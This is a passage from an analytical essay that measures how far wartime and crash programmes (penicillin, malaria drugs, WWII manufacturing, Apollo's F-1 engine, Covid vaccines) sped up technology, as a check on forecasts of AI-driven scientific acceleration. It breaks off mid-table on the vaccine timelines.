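British companies were too stretched by the war to help, so in the summer of 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which had experience of growing moulds, set out to raise the yield. The OSRD's medical committee persuaded reluctant drug companies to work on production. By March 1942, according to the Agricultural Research Service, the companies had produced only enough penicillin for one patient.

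The first large improvement came from changing what the mould fed on. Heatley could not get one of the ingredients he had used in England, and Andrew Moyer, the Peoria laboratory's expert on mould nutrition, suggested corn steep liquor, a waste product from making cornstarch. The liquor raised the yield tenfold, and adding milk sugar then doubled it.

The researchers also looked for a better mould. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, only one strain besides Fleming's type made any penicillin in a collection of 1,000 *Penicillium* strains. The Peoria staff searched local markets for rotten fruit, and Army transport crews sent them soil from wherever they landed. The strain that manufacturers eventually used came from a mouldy cantaloupe in Peoria and produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Scientists at the University of Wisconsin then exposed moulds to X-rays and ultraviolet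 light to create mutants with even higher yields.

Producers also needed a better way to grow the mould. At first it grew only on the surface of the liquid, so making more penicillin meant filling more flasks. In a deep tank the mould could grow throughout the liquid, but Distillations says this required a strain that still made useful amounts of penicillin when submerged. It also required constant stirring and sterile air. Time's *Science*, a 1944 news report, said that any bacteria that got in could destroy all the penicillin within three hours. It also said that tanks had cut the mould's growing cycle from six days to three.

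Manufacturers were already growing other moulds in deep tanks to make acids for food and drink, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* describes. Pfizer had used a mould to make citric acid since 1919, and its engineers had learned to bubble air through a stirred tank. The company could therefore apply more than twenty years of non-medical work to making penicillin. Its penicillin plant opened on 1 March 1944 with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks, and soon produced five times as much as the company had expected.

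The government and the companies also expanded production while researchers were still improving the process. In May 1943 the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, gave selected penicillin plants its highest priority. The table compares monthly American output over the next two years with the roughly one million units needed to treat a patient.

| Month | Units produced | Patients this could treat |
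|---|---|---|
| May 1943 | 60 million, according to Jain, or about 400 million, according to Time | 60 to 400 |
| May 1944 | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | 647 billion | 647,000 |

Gross and Sampat give a starting figure for penicillin output of 425 million units in December 1943, but that figure is almost certainly from an earlier month. HistoryNet reports 21 billion units for 1943, an average of 1.75 billion a month. Output was rising, so December's must have been well above that average.

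Over roughly the same period, the price of 100,000 units of penicillin fell from $20 to less than $1, so the cost of the drug for a typical patient fell from about $200 to under $10. But Time reported in 1944 that supply was well behind demand, because doctors were finding new uses for penicillin faster than manufacturers were finding new ways to make it.

The wartime programme sped up the production of penicillin and the engineering needed to make it on a large scale. Fleming had already discovered the drug, and the Oxford team had shown that it could treat infections in people. Three years passed between Florey's arrival in America and the output of June 1944. If peacetime companies would have needed ten, which is only a guess, the compression factor was 3.3. Counted from Fleming's discovery in 1928, the same seven-year saving gives a factor of only about 1.4, because 13 years had passed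 before the programme began.

The work on penicillin could have gone even faster. Companies were reluctant to share their production methods. Bush complained that a complete exchange would speed things up, and Albert Elder, who coordinated the programme for the War Production Board, later said the same. Some companies may also have delayed building plants because they feared that chemists would soon find a way to make penicillin without mould. If so, pursuing both approaches in parallel had a drawback, because the prospect of success in one discouraged investment in the other.

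### Why synthetic penicillin failed

That rival approach was chemical synthesis, building the penicillin molecule from simpler chemicals. The OSRD's medical committee preferred it from the start, expecting it to be cheaper and easier to scale up than growing mould. Nine companies, two universities and a Department of Agriculture laboratory worked on it, and some scientists promised results within months. None found a practical method before the war ended. The OSRD closed the programme once mould was producing enough penicillin.

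The chemists' main problem was that they didn't know how penicillin's atoms were connected, which they needed to know to plan a synthesis. In December 1943 Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* still gave the drug's unknown composition as the reason nobody could synthesise it. Researchers settled the structure only in 1945, according to *What's in a Name?*, using X-ray crystallography, which locates atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. The molecule's core turned out to be a beta-lactam, a ring of four atoms under so much strain that it breaks easily.

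Once chemists knew penicillin's structure, they still had to close its fragile ring without destroying the rest of the molecule, and it took them another twelve years, until 1957, to complete a full synthesis. Gross and Sampat also mention poor exchange of information between the British and American teams and a shortage of penicillin for experiments. Better organisation might have helped with both. The twelve-year delay suggests that the chemistry was the larger obstacle, although chemists were no longer working with wartime urgency.

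Growing penicillin was easier to speed up than synthesising it because the mould already made the molecule, and researchers only had to get more of it. They could change the food or the strain, measure the yield and keep whatever worked. These gains multiplied, so a tenfold improvement followed by a twofold one gave twenty times as much, whereas a half-finished synthesis gives no penicillin. Urgent work by talented people greatly sped up a task that they could improve step by step, but it could not ensure that a missing discovery would arrive on schedule.

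Better thinking might have shortened the search for penicillin's structure, and perhaps the search for a way to close the ring. But even a brilliant chemist would have needed pure penicillin to experiment on, and it was scarce for most of the war. The work still helped chemists develop valuable new penicillins in the 1950s.

### Malaria drugs

Doctors had long treated malaria with quinine, which comes from the bark of the cinchona tree. When Japan seized Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all its supply just as it was sending soldiers to places where malaria was common. German chemists had already developed an alternative, atabrine, which American companies had sold since the early 1930s. But the American version upset people's stomachs and discoloured their skin, and many doctors and officers feared it was too toxic to rely on.

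The OSRD's medical committee therefore looked for something better and spent over a fifth of its budget on malaria. Companies and universities contributed compounds, and the committee kept a central catalogue so that laboratories would not duplicate one another's work or overlook promising chemicals. Researchers studied or tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and tried 80 of them in people. This parallel search was far larger than the bomb project's, which covered five methods, and it was possible because each test was fairly small and laboratories could run many at once.

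The search identified chloroquine, which became a revolutionary treatment after the war, but the committee focused on it too late to help soldiers during the fighting. Atabrine helped them instead. Researchers checked its purity, tried different doses and developed better ways to measure its effects. They found that it was relatively safe after all and worked out how to limit its side effects. In 1943 General Douglas MacArthur effectively ordered his troops to take it, and by 1944 malaria cases had fallen sharply.

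Mary Ellen Condon-Rall, a historian whom Sampat quotes, wrote that by 1942 malaria research had moved faster in one year than in the previous ten. Taken literally, this is a compression factor of 10, the same as in the AI forecasts. However, her comparison describes the pace of research, not the arrival of a new treatment, and the previous ten years were a low baseline because American malaria research in the 1930s was disorganised and short of money. The programme sped up the screening and testing of drugs. It may also have brought chloroquine into use years earlier than peacetime research would have, but not in time for the war.

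The historian James Phinney Baxter thought if doctors had known as much about atabrine in 1941 as they did in 1944, the shortage of quinine would not have worried anyone. Doctors could learn how well the drug worked only by giving it to people and recording what happened. The OSRD's medical trials, which included tests of malaria drugs, sometimes used prisoners and people confined in institutions, so some of the speed came from practices that would not be allowed today.

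## Whether the war sped up technology as a whole

The wartime programmes sped up particular technologies, partly by taking scientists, factories and materials away from other work. Economists disagree about whether American technology as a whole advanced faster. Those who think it did usually start with evidence from the shipyards and aircraft factories, where each new ship or plane took less labour than the last.

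### Learning curves and Liberty ships

A learning curve describes how the cost of making something falls as producers gain experience. In its standard form, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output since the start doubles.

Suppose a shipyard needs a million hours of labour for its first ship, and each doubling of the number of ships built cuts the hours per ship by 20%. The second ship takes 800,000 hours, the fourth 640,000 and the eighth 512,000. The 128th, after seven doublings, takes about 210,000. Ship number *n* takes a million hours multiplied by *n* to the power of −0.32. The savings come ever more slowly as output grows, and after the 128th ship, the next 20% cut requires another 128 ships.

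The hours are invented, but the number of ships is about right. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018) notes that eighteen American yards built 2,710 Liberty ships (standard wartime cargo vessels), an average of about 150 per yard.

If experience alone lowers costs, a large order compresses progress. A shipyard launching eight ships a year would take 16 years to reach its 128th. If war orders raise the rate to 64 a year, it takes two years, which compresses progress by a factor of 8.

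But the yards were also getting new equipment and lowering quality. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records to add data on both. Including the equipment noticeably changed his estimates of the rate of learning, and he concluded that part of the measured gain came at the expense of quality. In a 1997 draft, he attributed virtually all of the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more equipment, lower quality, new production methods and fuller use of capacity. He measured quality by the risk that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. But the new methods were still technological progress. Field credits part of the gain to welding, which replaced riveting.

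Older learning-curve studies have another weakness. The military gave more orders to factories it expected to deliver quickly, so a factory might have built many aircraft because it was already efficient, rather than becoming efficient by building them. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) separates these effects using monthly records from 61 aircraft plants. The military's choice between bombers and fighters depended on the fighting, not on any one plant's efficiency, so Ilzetzki used the output of similar aircraft at other plants to isolate the changes in demand that came from strategy.

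An extra 1% of demand raised productivity on the average production line by about a third of a percent. The gains were larger in plants already working close to capacity, where managers switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, sent work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. This is good evidence that wartime demand made factories better at building a particular aircraft.

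### Productivity in manufacturing

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, or nearly a fifth in total. In 1948, with the factories back on civilian work, it was still about 9% below its 1941 level.

The table sets Field's wartime estimates beside the growth rates he gives for earlier and later periods.

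| Period | Change in US manufacturing productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1919 to 1929 | +5.1% |
| 1929 to 1941 | +3.1% |
| 1941 to 1944 | −3.7% |
| 1941 to 1945 | −5.1% |
| 1941 to 1948 | −1.4% |
| 1949 to 1973 | +1.5% |

To get the figure for 1941 to 1948, Field starts with the growth of output and subtracts the part that extra labour and capital can explain. He gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3. Output grew by 1.98% a year, labour by 1.94% and capital by 6.75%:

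1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) = −1.4

The estimate depends heavily on the capital figure. In his 2018 draft, Field counted only privately owned equipment and buildings, which grew by 3.9% a year. By that measure, productivity fell by 0.55% a year. The larger fall comes from adding the factories the government built, many of which were little use in peacetime. Jaworski and Yang (2025), in *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?*, cite estimates of the reusable share of wartime plant that range from 15% to 75%. Counting a useless factory as capital makes productivity look worse than it was, although Field believes his figures, if anything, understate how fast capital grew. Output per hour avoids this problem because it leaves capital out. Field found that it rose by only 0.04% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.2% a year from 1929 to 1941.

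Productivity could be lower in 1945 than in 1941 even if engineers knew no less, because it also falls when a factory waits for parts or its workers start on an unfamiliar product. Field thinks both happened on a huge scale. *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff, 2025) compares the war economy to Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A in 1927. Ford had to retool its whole production line, and its output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927.

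In 1942 much of American industry went through a similar change at once. Car makers stopped production that February and sent specialised tools and half-finished cars to be melted down. Field, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), reports that productivity dropped sharply in 1942 and recovered somewhat in 1943 as workers learned their new jobs. It fell again in 1944, when the military changed many of the products it wanted, and fell even faster in 1945, partly because the war effort was winding down.

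Shortages made matters worse. Japan cut off most of the supply of natural rubber, and German submarines disrupted oil supplies to the East Coast. Firms hoarded materials, so other factories had to keep stopping and restarting production.

Most of what workers learned was also specific to products for which demand collapsed after the war. Aircraft, ships and other transport equipment apart from cars rose from 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944, then fell to 2.7% in 1948. Factories scrapped most of the single-purpose machine tools they had relied on. The rush to build aircraft also did little to speed up their design. According to Field, every aircraft that saw significant use in the war had been designed before the United States entered it.

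### Gordon's case and the problem of measuring bombers

The economist Robert Gordon takes the opposite view in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that firms learned to produce efficiently under wartime pressure and kept using what they had learned. He estimates that total factor productivity across the economy grew by about 3.4% a year in the 1940s, compared with 1.8% in the 1930s.

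Field objects that measuring productivity growth from 1940 to 1950 counts the recovery from the Depression as wartime progress. Firms in a slump keep machines and staff they aren't fully using, which lowers productivity, and unemployment was still close to 15% in 1940. Starting in 1940 also makes the 1930s look worse, since that decade then ends in a slump.

When Field measures between years of high employment instead, the advantage of the 1940s disappears. Productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1929 to 1941 and by at most 2.6% a year from 1941 to 1948. Using a different measure of output, he puts growth in the later period at 1.3% a year. That growth came mainly from shops, wholesalers, railways and utilities, which had received little new equipment during the war.

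Field's choice of years is more convincing, because a recovery from mass unemployment is weak evidence about technology. Even on Gordon's figures, the acceleration was modest. If productivity would otherwise have kept growing at 1.8% a year, growth of 3.4% is a compression factor of about 1.9, compared with 10 for MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade.

In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) replies to a symposium on his book of the same name. He reports that Gordon remains unconvinced. Much of the reply is about how to measure output when products keep changing.

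Field's example is the switch from the B-24 bomber to the B-29, which cost about three times as much. Suppose a factory can make 300 B-24s in a year or, with the same workers and equipment, 100 B-29s. Productivity is unchanged if a B-29 is worth three B-24s, but has fallen by a third if it is worth two. The B-29 flew farther, carried more and had a pressurised cabin, but the government was the only buyer, so there is no market price to show what these improvements were worth. The cost of each model could fall steadily along its own learning curve even if the switch between them lowered productivity.

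Munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing output in 1944, so this is a large gap in the data. Wartime statisticians filled it with assumptions. The Commerce Department treated munitions prices as flat. Officials estimated more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production from hours worked, adjusted upwards for assumed productivity growth. An economist who uses that index to measure productivity will partly be measuring the growth that officials assumed.

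Field therefore relies more on comparing 1941 with 1948, both years when factories were mostly making civilian goods, than on his figures for the war years. He notes that less than about 5% of defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war had occurred by December 1941.

Other contributors to the symposium largely accepted Field's account but questioned its omissions. Meyer (2025), in *Commentary on The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, suggested that less experienced workers may have lowered productivity. Field answers that factories prized women's dexterity in electronics and small-parts assembly, and that experienced men had lost much of their advantage because the products were new to them too. Mitch (2025), in *Comments on Alexander Field*, asked whether the country could have mobilised better. If it could, some of the loss came from how the government ran the war economy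 rather than from the speed of change.

Rockoff suggested that wartime success made engineers more confident and managers more willing to fund them. His case study was his father, a rubber chemist, who filed an average of 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 afterwards. But Rockoff found no sign that the later patents drew on anything specific his father had learned in the war, and thought the main reason for the increase was probably that his father's employer had grown.

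### Patents and technology clusters

Wartime research had a more lasting effect on where and what Americans invented. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the patents from Bush's wartime research office, the OSRD. They grouped American patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that the OSRD had funded. They then compared how patenting changed between 1930 and 1970 in clusters with high and low shares.

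Before the war, patenting in the clusters that the OSRD later funded heavily followed the same trend as elsewhere, which suggests that the OSRD did not just choose places that were about to boom. A gap opened during the war, narrowed when the war ended and then widened for decades. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD funding. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.

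Communications patents in Middlesex County rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about their pre-war level, and by 1965 had reached more than ten times that level. Gross and Sampat found that neither the firms and patents the OSRD had funded nor later government funding could explain much of the growth in clusters like this one. They think the wartime work brought together enough skilled people and firms to attract others, who then learned from one another. This happened only in counties already among the top 5% for patenting before the war.

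These results are compatible with Field's because his comparison ends in 1948, before most of the growth in the clusters. The OSRD was also small. Its total spending was about 2% of the $26 billion that Jaworski and Yang report for new and expanded war facilities, so even very productive research could not have offset the disruption in the factories by 1948.

More importantly, a comparison between places can't show that the country as a whole invented more. Patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, and Gross and Sampat suggest that some inventive work may have moved to the heavily funded ones. To the extent that it did, the gap between the two groups overstates the national gain. Similarly, Jaworski and Yang estimate that a new war plant raised local productivity by about 10%, but that all the plants together raised national welfare by only about 0.6%. Their model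 leaves out new inventions, so it would miss any benefit from the research clusters.

Gross and Sampat also compared American patents with British and French ones. In the fields with the most OSRD funding, American patenting after the war was over 40% higher than the comparison would predict. Because they compared fields within each country, general war damage in Britain and France is unlikely to explain the result. This is strong evidence that the war turned American invention towards electronics and communications, but weaker evidence that it increased the total. Even if it did, manufacturing productivity grew less than half as fast from 1949 to 1973 as it had from 1929 to 1941.

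### What the war displaced

At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share. Nobody knows what scientists drawn into war work would otherwise have discovered, but some delays in civilian technology are easy to see.

Television is the clearest case of a technology that the war delayed. It was shown commercially at the New York World's Fair in 1939, but the government banned the production of sets from April 1942 to August 1945. Field estimates that the war delayed large-scale production by at least six years. By contrast, according to a 1946 MIT history quoted by Gross and Sampat, five years of wartime work advanced radar by 25 years. That would be a compression factor of 5, although MIT was judging its own laboratory. Counting radar but not television makes the war look better for technology than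 it was.

Car makers designed no new models for thirty months. Government investment in roads, bridges, water systems and hydroelectric power also nearly stopped. The stock of such infrastructure, which had contributed to the productivity gains of the 1930s, grew by 4.17% a year from 1929 to 1941 but by only 0.15% a year from 1941 to 1948.

There are also signs that the country produced fewer important inventions. Conversable Economist describes a study by Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy that identified breakthroughs by comparing the wording of American patents. A patent counted as a breakthrough if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. The number of breakthroughs peaked in the 1930s and was noticeably low during the war. The peak came mainly in the first half of the decade, so the war may not explain the whole decline.

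Vannevar Bush himself argued that the wartime programmes had used up basic knowledge faster than scientists were replacing it, in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report on how the government should support research in peacetime. If he was right, the war brought some applications forward but set back the groundwork for later ones. The government greatly increased its research funding after the war, which Gross and Sampat attribute partly to enthusiasm for Bush's report and to the public's belief that science had won the war.

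## The Moon landing, 1961 to 1969

Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon, was a peacetime crash programme. On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade. At that point only one American, Alan Shepard, had flown in space, on a fifteen-minute flight three weeks earlier. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, eight years and two months after the speech.

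### What existed in May 1961

The United States already had large rockets because it had spent the 1950s developing ballistic missiles. Shepard rode on an adapted Redstone missile. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 missile and then worked for the US Army, had been studying much bigger launchers since 1956. NASA's *Large Engines and Vehicles, 1958* describes his working group's April 1958 plan for a crewed Moon landing within ten years. The full plan covered 23 years, included missions to Mars and Venus, and would have cost $30 billion. The head of the aeronautics agency that was about to become NASA found it too bold and forbade anyone to take it out of headquarters without his approval. Yet the landing came little more than a year later than the plan proposed.

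Work on the engines was also under way. The first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that went to the Moon, used five F-1 engines. Each produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust, ten times as much as the largest American engine then in production. In 1955 the Air Force had paid Rocketdyne, a Californian engine maker, to study very large engines, and in June 1958 it ordered the design of the F-1. NASA took over the work and signed its own contract with Rocketdyne on 9 January 1959, when it had no rocket or mission for the engine. Rocketdyne first tested a complete F-1 on the day of Kennedy's speech.

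NASA probably met Kennedy's deadline only because of this head start. It approved the F-1 for crewed flights in September 1966, seven years and eight months after signing the contract for the engine. If NASA had signed on the day of the speech and the work had gone no faster, the first Saturn V would have flown 28 months later, in early 1970 instead of November 1967. Greater urgency might have shortened that delay, but the engine was already one of NASA's most urgent projects.

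### Combustion instability in the F-1

The F-1 burned about three tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen every second. A metal plate called the injector sprayed them into the combustion chamber through 6,300 small holes. Slightly uneven burning creates a pressure wave, which disturbs the spray and changes how fast the fuel burns. When the extra burning adds pressure in step with the wave, the wave grows, a problem engineers call combustion instability. In the F-1 the wave circled the chamber about 500 times a second, and with one early injector the pressure swings reached four times the average pressure. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine for NASA, recalls in NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon* that "it would burn through the thrust chamber in milliseconds".

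Early tests of the F-1 engine gave a misleading picture of its stability. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, count 44 injector tests in 1959 and early 1960, of which 20 became unstable. Rocketdyne then changed the design. Robert Biggs, who spent nine years on the engine, recalls in Fisher and Rahman's *Remembering the Giants* (2009) that the demonstration firings that followed looked stable, so the company concluded that the engine probably was too. But these firings lasted only about half a second at full flow. During the first year of tests on complete engines, instability occurred seven times, in about 10% of runs, and sensors shut the engine down before it caused any damage. After engineers raised the engine to full thrust, instability destroyed one on 28 June 1962.

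A few successful tests can easily miss an occasional fault. If a fault occurs in one run in ten, engineers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in one run in a hundred, they need 299. With five engines on each rocket, even a one-in-a-hundred fault would affect about one flight in twenty.

NASA and Rocketdyne brought in specialists from universities, industry and the Air Force, but they could not work out from theory what to build. In a memo that November, quoted in NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), von Braun wrote that ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of instability, so the industry had to use "almost a completely empirical approach". Engineers built an injector, fired it, changed it and fired it again. Von Braun added that a cure for one engine usually did not work on another. Rocketdyne had already learned this when it tried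 to enlarge a smaller engine's injector.

By January 1963 two more engines had been lost, and the head of NASA's crewed programme asked whether it was time to start on a backup. The engineers persuaded him that a backup would only take effort away from the F-1. NASA therefore relied on a single engine design, whereas the Manhattan Project had pursued several ways of making bomb material. NASA did use parallel approaches for the injector, though, and Rocketdyne tested 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal dividers that stick out from the injector's face. Engineers ran about 3,200 full-scale tests. Some 2,000 of them took place between October 1962 and September 1966, an average of ten a week.

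The engineers solved the problem with several changes to the injector. Baffles divided its face into 13 compartments and weakened the wave. Without baffles, no injector recovered from a disturbance. Wider fuel holes made larger drops, which burned farther from the injector, where the wave had less effect. The engineers then angled the oxygen jets away from the baffles, which cut the time a disturbance took to die out from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13.

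Theory did help the engineers choose what to try. Researchers at Princeton had found that the spinning wave depended on fuel burning close to the injector, which was a reason to test wider holes. But the engineers still had to find the right width by experiment, and wider holes turned out to cause a new kind of irregular pressure surge.

To prove that the fix worked, the engineers set off small bombs inside the running engine. Each held less than a gram of explosive powder, and the blast briefly doubled the pressure in the chamber. The engine passed if it returned to steady burning within 45 milliseconds. In early tests, instability had continued for more than 1,600 milliseconds. Because the engineers no longer had to wait for instability to occur by chance, they avoided hundreds of extra tests. NASA approved the injector in January 1965, two and a half years after the first engine was lost.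 All 65 F-1s that flew ran without instability.

The engineers had made the engine safe without fully explaining the problem. A Rocketdyne executive said in 1967 that the causes were "still not completely understood", and in 1993 Oefelein and Yang still considered data from full-scale tests the most reliable guide for designers. Better thinkers might have found the right injector in a few hundred tests instead of 2,000, but they would still have needed tests, because nobody had equations accurate enough to replace them.

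Four F-1 engines were also destroyed when a vane in the oxygen pump broke, each time between 107 and 111 seconds into the run. Two investigations found no reason for the timing, and the engineers decided it was a coincidence. They made some changes and stopped using any pump rotor in ground tests after 3,500 seconds of running, while no flight engine ran for more than about 800 seconds. Biggs remembered that people who knew the engine were relieved on every flight once 110 seconds had passed.

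### All-up testing

Rocket engineers normally tested a new rocket one stage at a time, so that they knew where to look if something went wrong. They flew a working first stage with water in place of the upper stages, then added a working second stage on a later flight.

George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's crewed programme in 1963, proposed all-up testing, in which the Saturn V's first flight would have all three stages working and carry an Apollo spacecraft. Von Braun, whose team built the rocket, thought this sounded reckless. In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, he explains how Mueller won the argument. A rocket with water-filled dummy stages would be much shorter than the real one and behave differently in flight, so the test would show less than it seemed to. Engineers could make the dummy stages full size and fill them with liquid hydrogen, but then they might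 as well fly working stages that burned it.

The earlier plan called for at least ten flights without a crew and a first landing on perhaps the seventeenth flight. With all-up testing, NASA flew the Saturn V only twice before putting astronauts on it. The third flight took a crew around the Moon at Christmas 1968, and the sixth landed a crew there. Those six launches spanned 20 months, with about four months between launches. Eleven more flights at the same pace would have delayed the landing until early 1973.

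A failure during all-up testing could destroy three stages and a spacecraft at once, leaving little evidence of which part had failed first. All-up testing also gave NASA much less flight experience before flying a crew. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers traced the faults and tested their remedies on the ground, and NASA put astronauts on the next Saturn V.

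Extensive ground testing made this gamble more reasonable. Rocketdyne fired each production engine at least twice, and NASA then fired all five together in the finished first stage. In one of these stage tests, a cover that a mechanic had left on a port caused a fuel leak and a fire. NASA had to scrap two engines, but it found the mistake before the stage flew.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. They were due to make the first crewed Apollo flight the following month. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, which makes many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut.

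NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fatal fire, so haste alone does not explain the accident. Like the F-1's first tests, that record was misleading, because a danger that rarely causes an accident can go unnoticed for years. But investigators also found poor design, workmanship and quality control in the spacecraft, which NASA and its contractor were under great pressure to deliver.

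NASA replaced flammable materials, fitted a hatch that opened outwards quickly and stopped using pure oxygen on the launch pad. The first crewed Apollo flight was in October 1968, 20 months late. The delay to the landing was probably shorter, because NASA kept working on the Saturn V and flew it twice without a crew in the meantime.

### Money and people

*Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) estimates that Apollo cost $25.8 billion at the time, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Adding the robotic Moon probes and Gemini, whose crews practised meeting other spacecraft in orbit, raises the total to $28 billion, or $338 billion in 2025 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, this is several times the cost of the atomic bomb. In 1966 NASA received about 4.4% of all federal spending.

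The money arrived quickly. The table uses yearly figures from The Space Review's *A new accounting for Apollo*, not adjusted for inflation. At the time, the government's financial year ended in June.

| Financial year | Committed to Apollo | Part spent on building facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.30 billion | $0.05 billion |
| 1963 | $2.00 billion | $0.56 billion |
| 1964 | $3.17 billion | $0.64 billion |
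| 1967 | $3.38 billion | $0.04 billion |
| 1969 | $2.45 billion | none |
| 1972 | $0.78 billion | none |

NASA had committed about 95% of its construction money by mid-1965, more than a year before the F-1 engine was approved for crewed flights. As in the Manhattan Project, the stages overlapped. NASA was building test stands, factories and launch pads while engineers were still working out how to keep the engine from destroying itself.

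NASA's staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. At its peak, Apollo employed some 400,000 people, most of them working for contractors. Rocketdyne had 11,000 employees when Kennedy gave his speech and 20,000 in 1965. It had 9,000 by the first landing and 2,500 by the last, in December 1972.

### Why the pace did not last

Spending on Apollo peaked in 1967 and had fallen by more than a quarter before anyone reached the Moon. It fell partly because most of the development work was finished. But Kennedy had set a goal that a single landing would meet. Once the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, neither Congress nor President Nixon wanted to keep paying at that rate. NASA stopped production after fifteen Saturn Vs, two of which never flew. It had sent 21 robotic missions to the Moon in seven years to prepare for the landings, then sent no more for nearly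 two decades.

Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, is a rough guide to how fast the work goes with less money. In 2017 the government made the Moon NASA's main goal for human exploration. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator told staff in September 2026 that the Artemis III mission was about three months late and could fly in summer 2027 at best. Its crew will practise docking in Earth orbit with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, but will not land on the Moon. NASA added this rehearsal in February 2026, the opposite of Mueller's decision to cut intermediate flights.

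In October NASA was aiming to land astronauts in 2028 on the next mission, Artemis IV, according to News Radio 1470's *NASA Reveals New Timeline For Artemis Moon Base Missions* (2026). NASA is keeping both landers in development for now. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that the agency will not choose one until tests show which is clearly better.

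If NASA meets this date, Artemis will have taken about 11 years, three more than Apollo, even though its engineers know that a landing is possible and have Apollo's records to work from. Lower funding explains much of the difference. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, expects Artemis to have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars. Apollo received about $42 billion in its peak year. NASA also has just 14,000 or so staff, after roughly one in five left in 2025. The comparison is not exact, because NASA also wants to build a base on the Moon, and it can buy services from private space companies that did not exist in the 1960s.

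### Decades of progress or one early result

Artemis also offers a way to estimate Apollo's compression factor. It will have spent an average of about $9.5 billion a year by 2028. At that rate, Apollo's $290 billion would have lasted about 30 years, and the first landing would have come around 1991. This gives a compression factor of about 3.7 counted from Kennedy's speech, or about 2.6 counted from the Air Force's 1955 engine study. The estimate assumes that a slower programme would have cost the same in total, but it might have cost less by avoiding waste caused by haste, or more by paying staff for longer.

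Using 2028 as the date of an unhurried first landing would raise the factor to about 8. That is too high, because after Apollo no country could be first, which removed much of the reason to hurry back.

Some of what Apollo's engineers learned lasted. The Saturn V's upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, and so did the Space Shuttle's main engines, on which Biggs worked for 34 years. But Apollo mostly achieved one result early. If it had advanced spaceflight as a whole by decades, NASA should have found it much easier to return to the Moon. Instead, the factories closed, the teams broke up, and nobody went back for more than half a century.

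The F-1 engine, for example, has more thrust than any single-chamber liquid-fuel engine flown since, but this is largely because rocket builders found other ways to lift heavy loads. SpaceX's Starship, which is larger than the Saturn V, takes off on 33 smaller engines. Like the steamship *Great Eastern*, the F-1 was far bigger than anyone needed for decades afterwards.

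## Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

Amodei's forecast is about biology and medicine, and the Covid-19 vaccines are the best recent example of how fast those fields can move in an emergency. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus around 11 January 2020. On 8 December Maggie Keenan, a 90-year-old in Coventry, received the first dose of an approved vaccine, according to the Simons Foundation's *Scabs and Failure*.

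The American company Moderna developed one of the two leading vaccines with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The German company BioNTech developed the other with Pfizer. Both use messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that builds proteins. The mRNA in these vaccines carries instructions for the spike, a protein on the virus's surface that helps it enter cells. The patient's cells make the spike, and the immune system learns to attack it.

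### Eleven months, step by step

Moderna's dates come mainly from its president's testimony to Congress (Hoge, 2021, *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*). The dates for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine come mainly from BioNTech's *Project Lightspeed*.

| Step | Moderna | Pfizer-BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
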